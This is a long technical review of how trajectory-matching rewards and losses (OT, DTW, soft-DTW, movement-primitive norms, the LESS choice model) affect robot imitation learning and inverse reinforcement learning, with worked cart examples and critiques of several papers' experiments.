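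In the first row, Seg-Match leads OT by 47 points, or about five per dataset. Two datasets account for 39 of those points: a hopping robot and a two-legged walker, both recorded while the policies controlling them were still being trained. Min-Dist does about as well as Seg-Match on both, so OT's low scores there probably have little to do with order. Min-Dist falls behind Seg-Match mainly on one other dataset, where its score varied greatly from run to run.

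No rule is consistently best, since each of the four comes first in at least one of the MuJoCo rows. Replacing cosine with Euclidean distance raises OT's score by 37 points and moves it from last place to first. That gain is nearly as large as the biggest gap between rules in the first row. With ReBRAC's default settings, Seg-Match scored 2 on one dataset where the other rules scored 47 or more. Zhu and colleagues say their survey concentrates on methods rather than performance comparisons because results depend on tasks and settings in this way.

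With a tuned ReBRAC learner, the four rules finish within seven points of each other in total score, or less than one point per dataset. ReBRAC has two coefficients that control how strongly it keeps the policy close to the recorded actions. Dong and colleagues tried 25 combinations for every rule and dataset and reported the best result, which raised Seg-Match from 2 to 44 on the dataset where it had failed. This is good evidence that any of the four rewards can produce a good policy. But the tuning relied on task scores, which someone who needs an imitation reward usually doesn't have.

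On AntMaze, Min-Dist had the highest total although it ignores order completely. Its lead over OT, about three points per maze and almost nothing with Euclidean distance, is too small to mean much, but ignoring order evidently did no harm. This may be partly because the corridors force the robot to pass through the middle of a maze to reach the far end. On Adroit, the scores varied too much between runs to tell which rule was better.

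Rewarding closeness to a good demonstration helped a great deal, but the exact definition of closeness made much less difference. Behavioural cloning, which uses no reward, scored 454 on MuJoCo and 103 on AntMaze, far below all four matching rules with IQL.

### Learning by trial

The results change when the learner has to gather its own experience. Dong and colleagues trained policies on the nine Meta-World tasks that Fu and colleagues used, with two demonstrations per task and the same low discount factor of 0.9.

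| Matching rule | Total over nine tasks | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Min-Dist | 0 | 0% |
| OT | 392 | 43.5% |
| Seg-Match, raw | 413 | 45.9% |
| Seg-Match, smoothed | 440 | 48.8% |
| TemporalOT | 450 | 50.0% |

Min-Dist never succeeded at any task. Like the subsequence DTW reward on its own, it gives a nearly perfect score to an arm that never moves.

Dong and colleagues conclude that online learning makes little or no progress without temporal constraints. That is true of Min-Dist, but OT, which also has no temporal constraint, succeeded in 43.5% of attempts. Unlike Min-Dist, OT requires the learner to cover the whole demonstration, so an arm that stays still is penalized for every frame it never reaches. Min-Dist's failure therefore seems to come more from ignoring coverage than from ignoring order. The low discount factor may also have helped OT.

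All Meta-World attempts at a given task have the same length, so Seg-Match reduces to the pointwise sum. It beat OT on all nine tasks, but by about two points or less on seven of them. The smoothed version of Seg-Match averages each reward with its neighbours in time, using a narrow filter that leaves nearly four-fifths of the weight on the step itself. This slight smoothing raised the total by 26 points, more than the 21-point gap between raw Seg-Match and OT, so that gap is weak evidence that order matters.

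TemporalOT leads OT by about six points here, down from almost 26 in Fu and colleagues' original experiment, because OT did better and TemporalOT did worse. About three-quarters of the remaining gap comes from two tasks, basketball and door-lock, where OT's success varied widely between runs.

Differences between the two experiments could explain this. Fu and colleagues had released demonstrations for only two of the tasks, so Dong and colleagues generated the others with the released code and found that some were suboptimal. Dong and colleagues also trained policies from camera images, which Fu and colleagues did only in a supplementary comparison. Huey and colleagues found no advantage for TemporalOT when the timing matched. Together, the three experiments suggest that a time window helps somewhat when the paces match, but how much depends heavily on the demonstrations and the training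 set-up.

### Adding demonstrations

Ignoring order also hurts offline performance more when there are several demonstrations. Dong and colleagues repeated the IQL experiments with 1, 5, 10 and 20 demonstrations. For each recorded trajectory, they computed rewards against each demonstration and kept the set with the highest total. As the number of demonstrations grew, scores fell for OT and Min-Dist, while Seg-Match and TemporalOT largely maintained their scores.

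They attribute the decline to matches between different phases of different demonstrations, but the procedure compares a recorded trajectory with one demonstration at a time, so it never combines phases from two of them. More likely, a poor trajectory gets more chances to match a demonstration in the wrong order. A rule that respects order makes such accidental matches less likely.

The quality of the demonstrations also changes. Dong and colleagues chose those with the highest task scores in each dataset, so the twentieth is no better than the first and often worse. A trajectory that closely matches the worst of the twenty can now get a high reward. This affects all four rules, so it alone cannot explain why only two declined, but it may make the mistakes of the other two more harmful.

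### Why recorded data can hide a bad ranking

Offline learners cannot find out what happens outside their recordings, so most are pessimistic and assign low values to actions that lead there. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) proves that a sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately maximises its reward subject to staying within the recorded data. If almost all the recorded behaviour is good, the learner will do well even with a bad reward.

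"Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning" reports experiments with about 16,000 trained policies, many of them given deliberately wrong rewards. Some learners received zero at every step, some random numbers, and some the true reward with its sign reversed. On several datasets of a hopping robot, the resulting policies often outperformed the recorded behaviour. Recordings of the robot end when it falls, so a learner trained to stay close to the data also tends to stay upright.

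The same reasoning applies to matching rules. Suppose every recording shows the cart moving only forwards. Scrambled, which OT ranks as perfect, is then unavailable, so it does no harm that OT ignores order. But if the recordings include both Late and Short, OT still ranks Short above Late, even though Short stops before the goal. Recorded data protect the learner only if they exclude the trajectories that the divergence wrongly favours.

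Li and colleagues also tested offline learning on 15 Meta-World tasks. Each dataset had ten trajectories from a scripted expert and 100 from the same expert with random noise added to its actions. The more pessimistic learners generally matched or beat behavioural cloning, even with zero, random or reversed rewards. Min-Dist never succeeded on Meta-World when the learner had to explore, although its reward contains far more information about the task than a reward that is always zero. The learners and some of the tasks differ, but the comparison strongly suggests that offline learning works with wrong rewards because of the recorded data rather than the kind of task.

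If this explanation is right, the reward should matter more when the recordings are varied. Li and colleagues found that wrong rewards usually did worse than the true one on the hopper and walker recordings made during training, which contain behaviour from many policies. These two datasets also produced most of the gap between OT and Seg-Match with IQL.

However, staying within the data does not explain everything. Dong and colleagues quote earlier MuJoCo results in which a method that gives all the unlabelled recordings a reward of zero scored a total of 495, little better than behavioural cloning and well below the matching rules. Li and colleagues recommend running offline learners with wrong rewards as a control, to separate the effect of the reward from that of the data. In a comparison of matching rules, this control would show how much the choice of rule could matter on a given dataset.

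### A bound on what Min-Dist can lose

Dong and colleagues also derive a limit on how much worse an offline learner can do with Min-Dist than with OT. In simplified notation, it is:

J(OT policy) − J(Min-Dist policy) ≤ (G_data − G_min − αD) / (1 − γ) + sampling error

J is a policy's expected return under the OT reward. G_data is the average amount by which the OT reward exceeds the Min-Dist reward over the recorded steps, counting only steps where the two differ. G_min is the same average over the steps the Min-Dist policy takes. D measures how far the Min-Dist policy departs from the recorded behaviour, α is the strength of the learner's penalty for doing so, and γ is the discount factor.

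The limit is small if the two rewards differ by about the same amount on the recorded data as on the Min-Dist policy's own path. This can happen with very good recordings, where most states are close to the demonstration and both rewards are high. It can also happen with poor recordings, where both rewards are low on most of the data and the policy finds the few good stretches. The penalty term lowers the limit further, because the learner departs from the recordings only when the expected gain in reward is at least as large as the penalty.

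The bound measures success by the OT reward, so it can show that a Min-Dist learner would also do well under OT, but not that either learner would complete the task. If OT ranks a wrong trajectory first, a policy can have a small loss under the bound and still be wrong. Dong and colleagues support the bound with task scores, such as similar totals for the two rules with a tuned ReBRAC, but these do not test the inequality directly. The bound also depends on a fixed set of recordings, so it does not cover online learning.

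### Selecting a policy when the true reward is hidden

A divergence can also influence the result after training, when someone chooses among finished policies. Researchers commonly choose using the task's true reward, as in the tuned ReBRAC experiment. Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning* that a real imitator has no such reward, and studied alternatives.

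One study trained more than 10,000 agents on nine simulated tasks, five in locomotion and four with a robot hand. The agents used behavioural cloning, an adversarial method similar to GAIL, or a method that minimises an upper bound on a transport distance. To simulate a practitioner's search, the study repeatedly drew 25 hyperparameter settings at random, picked the resulting policy that scored best on a substitute for the reward, and measured how well that policy did under the true reward.

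The best substitute was the OT distance between the states the agent visited and those in the demonstrations. It selected policies whose returns were close to the demonstrator's on both groups of tasks. The mean squared error between the agent's actions and the expert's at the expert's states did worse. The reward the agent was trained on was usually worse still, partly because adversarial training keeps changing that reward. On the robot-hand tasks, each of the three methods did much better when the settings were chosen using the true reward, so published results that choose settings this way can overstate how well a method would work in practice.

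This earlier result is evidence that a divergence that ignores order can evaluate policies well. The conditions were favourable, though, because all the candidates came from agents trained to imitate. Few of them would have visited the right states in a badly wrong order, much as good recordings exclude such behaviour offline. The experiment also compared a transport distance between states with a pointwise error between actions, so it doesn't show whether OT would select better policies than DTW or a pointwise sum over the same states.

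Action error favours behavioural cloning, which trains by minimising it. When Hussenot and colleagues used action error to choose the algorithm as well as the settings, the result was about as good as behavioural cloning alone, even on tasks where another algorithm was better. An appendix to *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning* confirms that behavioural cloning produced the policies with the lowest action error, although they were clearly not the best ones.

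The same thing can happen with any divergence. The pointwise sum, DTW and OT each give the lowest score to a different one of the cart's three attempts, so three researchers who each trained with a different one could all report that their own attempt scored best. A low score on the training divergence is good evidence that training worked but no evidence that the divergence describes the right goal, because any error in the divergence affects the policy and its evaluation in the same way.

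However, training on a measure does not guarantee the best score on it. Papagiannis and Li trained policies to minimise a Sinkhorn distance. On the hopper and the walker, AIRL had the lowest Sinkhorn distance in nine of ten comparisons, although it is an adversarial method that trains on a different objective. The paper also reports the true reward, so readers can check the policies against a measure that was not used to train them.

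## Supervised training with exact-step and time-tolerant losses

In behavioural cloning, the divergence is the training loss, so no program has to convert it into rewards, and the robot can learn without first succeeding by chance. But a cloned policy usually has to fit many recordings at once, often from people who work at different speeds, and the loss determines what the policy does where the recordings differ.

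### How exact-step losses penalise timing

Many current robot policies predict a chunk of actions, such as the next eight, from a single observation. The usual loss compares predicted action n with recorded action n and averages the absolute (L1) or squared differences. This is the pointwise sum again, applied to actions instead of states.

Suppose the cart's actions are displacements. Over eight steps, the demonstrator waits, moves forward one stop at step 4 and waits again: (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0). A policy that predicts the same move one step late is wrong at steps 4 and 5, so its absolute differences add up to 2. A policy that predicts no movement is wrong only at step 4, for a total of 1. L1 therefore ranks not moving above making the right move one step late. This is less of a problem for longer movements, because at constant speed, not moving ranks higher only when the delay is more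 than half the movement's duration.

Something similar happens when demonstrators disagree. Suppose three people make this move from the same starting view, one at step 3, one at step 4 and one at step 5. Under L1, the best prediction at each step is the median action, which is always to stay still because at least two of the three people are still at every step. Under squared error, the best prediction is the mean, which moves the cart a third of a stop at each of steps 3, 4 and 5. The cart reaches the right stop, but at a speed nobody demonstrated.

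### A time-tolerant term in SURE

Zhang, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *SURE*, add a soft-DTW term to an exact-step loss. Their policy is a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images, readings from the robot's own body and a written instruction, and outputs a chunk of arm movements. They argue that exact-step losses can make such a model copy the speed of particular demonstrators instead of the behaviour they have in common. Their loss is:

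L = L_L1 + 0.05 L_KL + 0.5 (L_DTW + L_end)

L_L1 is the ordinary exact-step loss on actions. L_KL is a weak term that keeps the model's predicted probabilities close to a narrow bell curve around each recorded action. L_DTW is soft-DTW in its corrected form, with squared distance as the ground cost. It compares running totals of the actions, which give the arm's position relative to the start of the chunk. L_end is the distance between the two chunks' final positions.

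The example with one demonstrator shows what the new terms add. The table uses ordinary DTW for simplicity and includes the pointwise squared error on positions, a loss that SURE doesn't use.

| Loss, summed over eight steps | Moves one step late | Never moves |
|---|---|---|
| L1 on actions | 2 | 1 |
| Squared error on positions | 1 | 5 |
| DTW on positions | 0 | 5 |
| Endpoint error | 0 | 1 |

Under SURE's weights, the late move now ranks far above no movement. For the three demonstrators who move at different steps, the average loss without the KL term is 0.17 for a policy that moves at step 4 and 3.13 for one that never moves.

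An exact copy of the recorded actions is still the only perfect imitation, because the L1 term is zero only for that copy. SURE changes the ranking of imperfect imitations, which matters because no single prediction can match three people who move at different times.

The tolerance also applies only within a chunk, which is eight actions on LIBERO. Both soft-DTW and the endpoint term compare the end of the predicted chunk with the end of the recorded one. If the demonstrator covers eight stops in a chunk and the policy moves at half speed, the policy finishes four stops short and both terms penalise it. The arm can redistribute its time within each chunk with little penalty, but it still has to cover about the same ground in every eight steps.

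Zhang and colleagues leave the gripper out of the soft-DTW term on LIBERO, so only the exact-step loss governs when it closes. If the arm arrives a step late, the gripper could close too early by following the demonstrator's schedule, although the L1 term on the arm's movements also discourages the delay.

The smoothing parameter also affects how tolerant the loss is of timing differences. Zhang and colleagues lower it from 0.1 to 0.005 over the first half of training on LIBERO. Corrected soft-DTW penalises delays less as the smoothing decreases, so the policy gets more freedom over timing as training goes on.

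### What the ablation isolates

SURE's second new component is a decoder that predicts a probability for each of 256 values along every axis of movement and outputs their probability-weighted average. Zhang and colleagues removed each component in turn and trained for 10,000 steps on LIBERO-Spatial, one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks. The table gives success rates.

| | With soft-DTW | Without soft-DTW |
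|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic decoder | 99.0% | 97.4% |
| Ordinary decoder | 96.8% | 94.4% |

Soft-DTW raised the success rate by 1.6 points with the new decoder and by 2.4 without it. The gain in both settings is encouraging, but all four results come from a single seed. If each policy had 500 attempts, the standard number for these tasks, the gains would be 8 and 12 more successes. Each would be a little under two standard errors, before allowing for variation between training runs, which cannot be estimated from one seed.

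Even if the improvement is real, it may not come from tolerance of timing. The soft-DTW and endpoint terms share a coefficient, and Zhang and colleagues do not specify whether the version without soft-DTW kept the endpoint term. Soft-DTW also compares positions, whereas L1 compares individual actions. In the cart example, even an exact-step loss on positions is lower for the late move (1) than for no movement (5). A version of SURE with that loss in place of soft-DTW would separate the effect of comparing positions from the effect of tolerating timing differences, but the ablation doesn't include one.

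No experiment in the paper deliberately varies the demonstrators' speed. The closest is a test on real robot arms, for which several people recorded 50 demonstrations of each of six tasks, with natural differences in speed and route. SURE succeeded in 57.5% of attempts, compared with 41.7% for OpenVLA-OFT, an earlier method with the same underlying model and an exact-step loss. SURE did better on five tasks but worse at pouring water, where it succeeded in 8 of 20 attempts and OpenVLA-OFT in 11. The two methods have different decoders as well as different losses, so the comparison provides little evidence about the effect of soft-DTW alone.

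The gap between the two methods was wider with less training data. With only a tenth of the LIBERO-Spatial demonstrations, SURE succeeded in 93.8% of attempts and OpenVLA-OFT in 72.4%. A time-tolerant loss might help most when data are scarce, because the policy would need fewer examples to learn that small delays are harmless. But Zhang and colleagues ran the ablation only with the full data, so it is unknown how much of the 21-point gap is due to soft-DTW.

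A more direct test would be to speed up or slow down random segments of the recordings, as Huey and colleagues did, and then train the same model with and without the soft-DTW term. If the term works for the reason Zhang and colleagues give, its advantage should grow as the timing becomes more uneven.

### Policies written as dynamical systems

Some control policies learn a rule for how the robot's position should change over time. Training either compares the whole predicted trajectory with the recording or compares velocities point by point. Engineers like these policies because they can prove the robot will reach its target even after someone pushes it off course.

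Abyaneh and colleagues train contractive policies with soft-DTW as the loss. These policies have the stronger guarantee that trajectories from different starting points converge exponentially, so a robot that starts in an unfamiliar place soon behaves much like one that started where the demonstrator did.

The loss compares the predicted trajectory with every demonstration and gives more weight to demonstrations that started nearby. The theorem that bounds how far the robot can end up from the expert assumes squared error and trajectories of equal length, so it covers the rejected exact-step loss but not the soft-DTW loss used in training.

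The experiments vary the network's size, its invertible layers and the contraction property, but do not compare training with soft-DTW against training with squared error. The policies work well, but the experiments do not show that tolerance of timing is the reason.

Abyaneh, Sosa Guzmán and Lin (2024), in *Globally Stable Neural Imitation Policies*, use a loss based on the shape of the movement. Their method, SNDS, processes the data with a square-root velocity function (SRVF), a tool for comparing curves that normalises velocity. The formula they give divides each displacement by its length, which removes speed and keeps direction. It is undefined wherever the demonstrator stands still. The loss is then:

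L = w₀ (π(x_s) − v_s)² + Σ wᵢ (x_{s+i−1} + π(x_{s+i−1}) Δt − x_{s+i})²

Here π(x) is the velocity that the policy predicts at position x, v_s is the recorded velocity at sample s, Δt is the time between samples, and the w's are weights. The first term is plain squared error on velocity. The second is meant to stop small velocity errors from building up into large position errors.

As written, though, every prediction in the second term starts from a recorded position, so errors cannot build up. The expression in brackets, divided by Δt, is the difference between the predicted velocity and the recorded average velocity over one time step, so the second term is another squared velocity error, multiplied by Δt². Both terms compare matching samples, so any tolerance of speed differences has to come from the preprocessing. Here too, the experiments compare complete methods and do not test the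 loss against plain squared error.

The form of the policy also restricts timing in SNDS. The velocity depends only on the current position, and the stability condition requires progress at every position except the target, so the robot can slow down partway but cannot wait there and then set off again. Osa and colleagues note that time-invariant systems of this kind cannot represent time-dependent behaviour. A system like this used to glue two parts together could not reproduce the pause, whichever loss it was trained with.

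Neither paper compares training losses, but the results for the contractive policies show that the choice of measure can change which trained policy looks better. The table gives errors from unfamiliar starting points for SNDS and SDS-EF, another method with a stability guarantee. The numbers in the dataset names are state dimensions.

| Dataset | SNDS, squared error | SDS-EF, squared error | SNDS, soft-DTW | SDS-EF, soft-DTW |
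|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting, 2 | 2.73 | 1.78 | 6.91 | 7.13 |
| Handwriting, 4 | 3.65 | 2.33 | 9.85 | 10.21 |
| Robot arm, 6 | 1.58 | 1.15 | 3.27 | 2.67 |
| Robot arm, 14 | 6.88 | 11.10 | 12.17 | 10.44 |

The two measures disagree about whether SDS-EF or SNDS is better on three of the four datasets. On handwriting, SDS-EF has about a third less squared error but slightly more soft-DTW error, as one would expect if more of SNDS's error came from pace than from route. The soft-DTW gaps on handwriting are much smaller than the spread between runs, so it is safer to treat them as ties. The contractive policy had the lowest error on both measures on all four datasets, so its lead does not depend on being scored with its own training loss.

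### Two exact-step losses, two readings of one demonstration

When a robot has to adapt a demonstration to a new end point, different exact-step losses can imply different goals, even if timing isn't an issue.

Dynamic movement primitives (DMPs) are a standard tool for this. *Movement Primitives in Robotics* (Gutierrez, Cloud and Beksi, 2026), a survey of more than 700 papers, describes how they work. A virtual spring with a damper pulls the robot towards the end point, and an extra force learned from the demonstration bends the motion into the demonstrated shape. To reach a new end point, the program moves the spring's target and reuses the learned force.

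Nothing in this procedure explicitly measures how far the new movement is from the old one. But Dragan, Muelling and colleagues (2015), in *Movement Primitives via Optimization*, proved that a commonly used version of DMPs adapts a demonstration by solving this problem:

minimise (τ − τ_demo)ᵀ M (τ − τ_demo), where τ has the new start and end

Here τ is the new trajectory, τ_demo is the demonstration and M is a matrix that sets the penalty for each kind of difference between them. Every suitable M defines a norm, or measure of length, for this difference. DMPs correspond to one particular M, and Osa and colleagues add that CHOMP, a method for planning smooth robot movements, often uses the norm it defines.

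Suppose the demonstration is (0, 1, 2, 3, 4) and the cart has to end at stop 6. If M penalises squared errors in position at each step, the best trajectory is (0, 1, 2, 3, 6), which matches the demonstration until the last step and then jumps three stops. If M instead penalises squared errors in the size of each step, the best trajectory lengthens each of the four steps by half a stop, giving (0, 1.5, 3, 4.5, 6).

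| Trajectory | Squared position error | Squared step-size error |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 0, 1.5, 3, 4.5, 6 | 7.5 | 1 |

The first trajectory follows the demonstration as an instruction to be at these places, and the second follows it as an instruction to move in this way. The first is right if the stops are shelves where the cart has to collect something, but the second is much better if the cart is carrying soup. The recording is the same in both cases, and both losses give an exact copy a perfect score, so the losses differ only because the end point has moved.

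SURE's loss combines both readings. Its L1 term compares actions, which are step sizes on LIBERO, and its soft-DTW and endpoint terms compare positions. A driving policy that predicts waypoints at fixed times is closer to the first reading.

The result also depends on what else the designer holds fixed. If the cart has to keep the demonstrated speed on its first and last steps, and the loss penalises changes in acceleration, the best trajectory is (0, 1, 3, 5, 6), which is faster in the middle than at either end.

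### Different versions of movement primitives

DMPs come in versions that adapt movements differently. In the original equations, the learned force is multiplied by the distance from start to end, so moving the end point rescales the whole movement. Suppose the cart goes out to stop 4 and comes back to stop 1, as (0, 2, 4, 2, 1). If the end moves from stop 1 to stop 2, every position doubles, and the cart travels out to stop 8. If a demonstration ends where it began, the distance is zero and the learned force disappears. Gutierrez and colleagues describe generalisation to new end points as a weakness of DMPs and report a later version that no longer multiplies the force by this distance.

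Under the step-size norm, the same change of end point adds only a quarter of a stop per step, giving (0, 2.25, 4.5, 2.75, 2). With any fixed M, the correction depends on how far the ends move, not on the demonstration's shape. The rescaling version therefore doesn't minimise a fixed norm, so Dragan and colleagues' result cannot apply to it.

All these norms compare trajectories at matching time steps, so they all penalize delays. DMPs have a setting for total duration, but it scales the whole movement evenly, so a pause still takes up the same share of the time. *Phase-independent Dynamic Movement Primitives with applications to human–robot co-manipulation* describes a version that removes this restriction by recording the path as a function of distance travelled instead of time. A pause covers no distance, so the stored path does not include it. A separate program can then compute the fastest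 timing within the robot's speed and acceleration limits.

### Learning the norm from further demonstrations

The right norm depends on the purpose of the movement, so Dragan and colleagues propose letting the robot learn from the user how to adapt a demonstration. They report that a more suitable norm can significantly improve how accurately the robot generalises.

In the cart example, one more demonstration could settle which norm to use. If the same person, asked to finish at stop 6, drives (0, 1, 2, 3, 6), the position norm explains the change. If the person drives (0, 1.5, 3, 4.5, 6), the step-size norm does. The person may do something in between. With equal weight on the two penalties, the best trajectory is about (0, 1.1, 2.3, 3.8, 6), which stays near the demonstrated stops at first and makes up most of the distance at the end. A program could learn the norm by adjusting the weights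 until the predicted trajectories match the person's.

In *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan (2015) aims for motion that matches what an observer expects. Observers' expectations differ, which is a reason to learn from the particular person who will work with the robot. A robot with few joints can learn a complete cost function from that person's demonstrations, as in IRL. This becomes intractable with many joints, so Dragan instead adapts individual demonstrations by minimising a norm. Inferring the norm is less ambitious than inferring a full reward function, because the norm only has to describe how a known movement should change.

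But it also has an identifiability problem. For a given norm and a fixed start, the correction is proportional to how far the end point moves, so we can use a demonstration that ends at stop 6 to predict what the person would do for stop 5 or stop 8. But many different matrices M produce the same correction when only the end moves, and some of them produce different corrections when the start moves too. We need demonstrations from new starting points to distinguish those matrices.

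## Studies that recover a person's objective from movement

Most experiments on trajectory divergences measure whether a robot completes a task, so researchers have to work out the inferred goal from the robot's behaviour. Some IRL methods instead output a cost function (a reward with its sign reversed) with only a few weights, which researchers can compare with what the demonstrator wanted. A trajectory divergence can affect these weights either by measuring how well a fitted cost reproduces the demonstration or by being part of the assumed model of how people choose between similar movements.

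### Fitting a cost and a clock together

Jin, Murphey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Sparse Demonstrations*, ask the demonstrator for a few keyframes instead of a full recording. A keyframe is a position that the robot should pass through, with the time at which the person expects it to get there. Those times may not suit the robot, which might have weaker motors than a human arm, so the method fits a cost function and a time-warping function together. In simplified notation, it minimises

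L(p, w) = ‖y₁ − x_p(w(τ₁))‖² + … + ‖y_N − x_p(w(τ_N))‖²

yᵢ is keyframe i and τᵢ is its expected time. The vector p holds the cost weights, and x_p(t) is the robot's position at time t if it follows the optimal trajectory under those weights. The function w converts the person's time into the robot's time. It always increases, so the keyframes stay in order.

The program alternates between computing the optimal trajectory for the current weights and adjusting p and w to bring that trajectory closer to the keyframes.

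Like DTW, this method changes the timing before it measures the error, but it allows far fewer changes. In most of the experiments w(τ) = βτ, where β is a single positive number, so the program can only stretch or squeeze the whole movement evenly. That corrects for a demonstrator who was slow throughout, but it cannot remove a pause.

### What a fixed clock does to the fitted cost

A cart that controls its own speed illustrates what the warp changes. Suppose the cart minimizes the total over time of p d² + v², where d is its distance to the goal, v is its speed and p is the weight on reaching the goal. With no time limit, its best speed is √p × d, so the distance shrinks exponentially and halves every 0.69/√p seconds.

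If the keyframes show the distance halving every second, the fitted weight is 0.48. If a more cautious operator demonstrates the same trip at half the speed, the distance halves every two seconds. With the clock fixed (β = 1), the fitted weight drops to 0.12. The lower weight represents a weaker desire to reach the goal, although the operator was only being more cautious. If a designer later added a penalty for passing near a glass, the cart with the lower weight would probably also take a wider detour.

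With a free clock, β = 0.5 explains the slow recording and the weight can stay at 0.48. But a weight of 0.12 with β = 1 fits just as well, as does 1.92 with β = 0.25, because the keyframes determine only the product β√p. The warp stops the operator's pace from distorting the weight, but pace was also the only evidence in this example of how much the operator cared about arriving soon. Determining the scale of the weight therefore requires something else, such as a known starting speed or a second term in the cost.

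### Experiments with an arm and a drone

Jin and colleagues tested whether their method could recover a known cost and clock. They simulated a two-joint arm with four cost weights, each set to 3, and β = 5, took keyframes from its trajectory, and started the search from random values. The arm's starting speed was known, which helps separate the clock from the weights. With four or more keyframes, the method recovered all four weights and β. With three or fewer, the fitted trajectory still followed the keyframes, but the weights and clock were wrong.

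They explain this by noting that the keyframes must supply at least as many numbers as there are unknowns. Each keyframe supplies two joint angles, so three keyframes supply six numbers for five unknowns. Three were still not enough, so the condition is necessary but not sufficient. The close fit alone gave no sign that the cost was wrong.

In a simulated drone task, a person places five keyframes around two gates that the drone has to fly through. The cost is a nine-weight polynomial in the drone's position. The final loss was 7.84 with roughly even keyframe times and 8.35 with random times sorted to keep the keyframes in order. These losses correspond to typical errors of 1.25 and 1.29 units per keyframe, so the timing hardly affected the fit.

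Jin and colleagues attribute this to the time-warping function, which they say adapts to the times the person gives. That can only be part of the explanation, because the warp in this experiment multiplies every time by the same number and so cannot undo uneven spacing. The nine cost weights may have changed to fit the remaining unevenness, in which case the random times did change the inferred objective. The comparison covers the loss and the flight path for one random draw, but not the weights.

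The experiments also do not include a version without time warping, so they do not show how much the warp contributes. In separate tests with more flexible warps, uniform stretching of time accounted for most of what the method learned.

The learned cost generalised well to new conditions. From three new starting points and with one new landing place, the drone passed within 0.96 to 1.69 units of the relevant keyframes on average. From one of the new starting points, a method that copies the trajectory's shape instead of learning a cost averaged 3.47 units, compared with 1.69 for the learned cost. Each distance is from a keyframe to the nearest point on the flight path, regardless of when the drone was there, so it measures the route but not the pace.

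Another version of the experiment shows why being able to read the cost is useful. Apart from a small effort penalty and a fixed landing cost, the cost could depend only on the drone's distance from the four gate posts. The learned weights attracted the drone to all four posts. This reproduced the flight through the gates, but the person presumably wanted the drone to avoid hitting the posts. With only repelling weights allowed, the drone flew around the gates and the loss rose from 13.4 to 112.4. A designer who reused the attractive weights for an ordinary pillar would send the drone towards it.

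### Costs that stretch with the movement

Davchev, Bechtle and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Time-Invariant Reward Functions through Model-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, come closer to testing the effect of tolerating differences in timing. Their cost penalises distance from the goal, with a weight that varies during the movement. One version builds this weight from a row of overlapping bumps along the time axis. For a longer demonstration, the program spreads the bumps out so that each still covers the same part of the route.

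The program computes the stretch directly, by dividing a base duration by the demonstration's duration, so it avoids the trade-off between weight and clock in the cart example. Davchev and colleagues compared costs learned with and without this scaling on two simulated tasks, placing an object and inserting a peg. They report that the scaled costs could be learned from demonstrations of different durations and then used at new speeds and with new goal positions.

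This stretch is also uniform, so it has the same limitation as a single β. If two demonstrations each last ten seconds but one begins with a five-second pause, the program stretches neither. Half of the weights then describe the pause in one recording and the first half of the movement in the other.

*Learning Human Reaching Optimality Principles from Minimal Observation Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) both describe a reach with seven candidate costs taken from research on human motor control. They divide each recording into equal time windows and fit separate weights in each window, on the view that people do not follow one cost function for a whole movement. Because the windows are fixed, a hesitation before reaching shifts the rest of the movement into later windows and could be mistaken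 for a change of strategy.

### Near-duplicate routes

People don't always choose the best movement, so many IRL methods assume that they choose better movements more often. In the usual version, the Boltzmann model, the probability of a trajectory ξ is proportional to e^(R(ξ)), where R is its reward. In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) argue that this model goes wrong when some trajectories are nearly the same.

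Suppose a person can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, and both routes are equally good. The Boltzmann model gives each a probability of 50%. Adding two routes on the right that differ from the existing one by a few centimetres lowers the probability of each route to 25%. This halves the predicted chance of going left, although the person still faces much the same choice.

LESS (Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections) divides each trajectory's weight by the number of options that resemble it:

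P(ξ) ∝ e^(R(ξ)) / (sum over all options ξ′ of s(ξ, ξ′))

The similarity s is highest for trajectories with identical features and falls towards zero as their features differ more. If we set its highest value to 1 and treat the three right-hand routes as identical, the sum is 1 for the left route and 3 for each right-hand one. The left route then gets 1/(1 + 3 × 1/3), or 50% again. If the similarity between the right-hand routes is 0.9, the left route gets 48%.

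The same correction changes what an observer infers from a choice. Suppose a person is equally likely to have no preference or to prefer the left enough to triple the left route's weight. The table gives the probability, after one choice, that the person prefers the left.

| Observed choice | Two routes, either model | Four routes, Boltzmann | Four routes, LESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 60% | 67% | 60% |
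| One of the right-hand routes | 33% | 40% | 33% |

Adding two near-copies on the right raises the probability that the Boltzmann observer assigns to a preference for the left, whichever way the person goes. The observer infers too much from a choice with few near-copies and too little from a choice with many. LESS gives the same answers with or without the added copies.

Bobu and colleagues tested the prediction on people recruited online, who chose a path across a small grid. With one good route on each side, 47.5% chose the left. A separate group of 37 people saw one good route on the left and three similar ones on the right, and 41% chose the left. The Boltzmann model predicted 23% and LESS predicted 47.5%. The result differs significantly from the Boltzmann prediction and is good evidence against it. It does not differ significantly from the LESS prediction, but with so few people the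 true share could be anywhere from about 25% to 56%, so the extra routes may still have drawn some people away from the left. Participants also favoured one of the three right-hand routes, which neither model predicted.

Simulations then measured how much the choice of model affects inference. A program generated 1,200 sets of demonstrations from each model, then tried to recover the reward using each of the two models. Inference was significantly better when the observer's model matched the one that generated the demonstrations, whichever model that was. The advantage of LESS therefore depends on people behaving as it predicts, and the main evidence that they do is the small online study.

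### The same comparison on a real arm

Twelve people also guided a seven-joint robot arm as it carried a coffee mug. Depending on the task, they had to keep it close to the table, away from a laptop or away from their own body. Nobody knew the true reward, so Bobu and colleagues measured how consistent the inferred rewards were. A program cannot list every possible arm movement, so it compares the demonstration with a random sample of alternatives. A good method should infer much the same reward from different samples.

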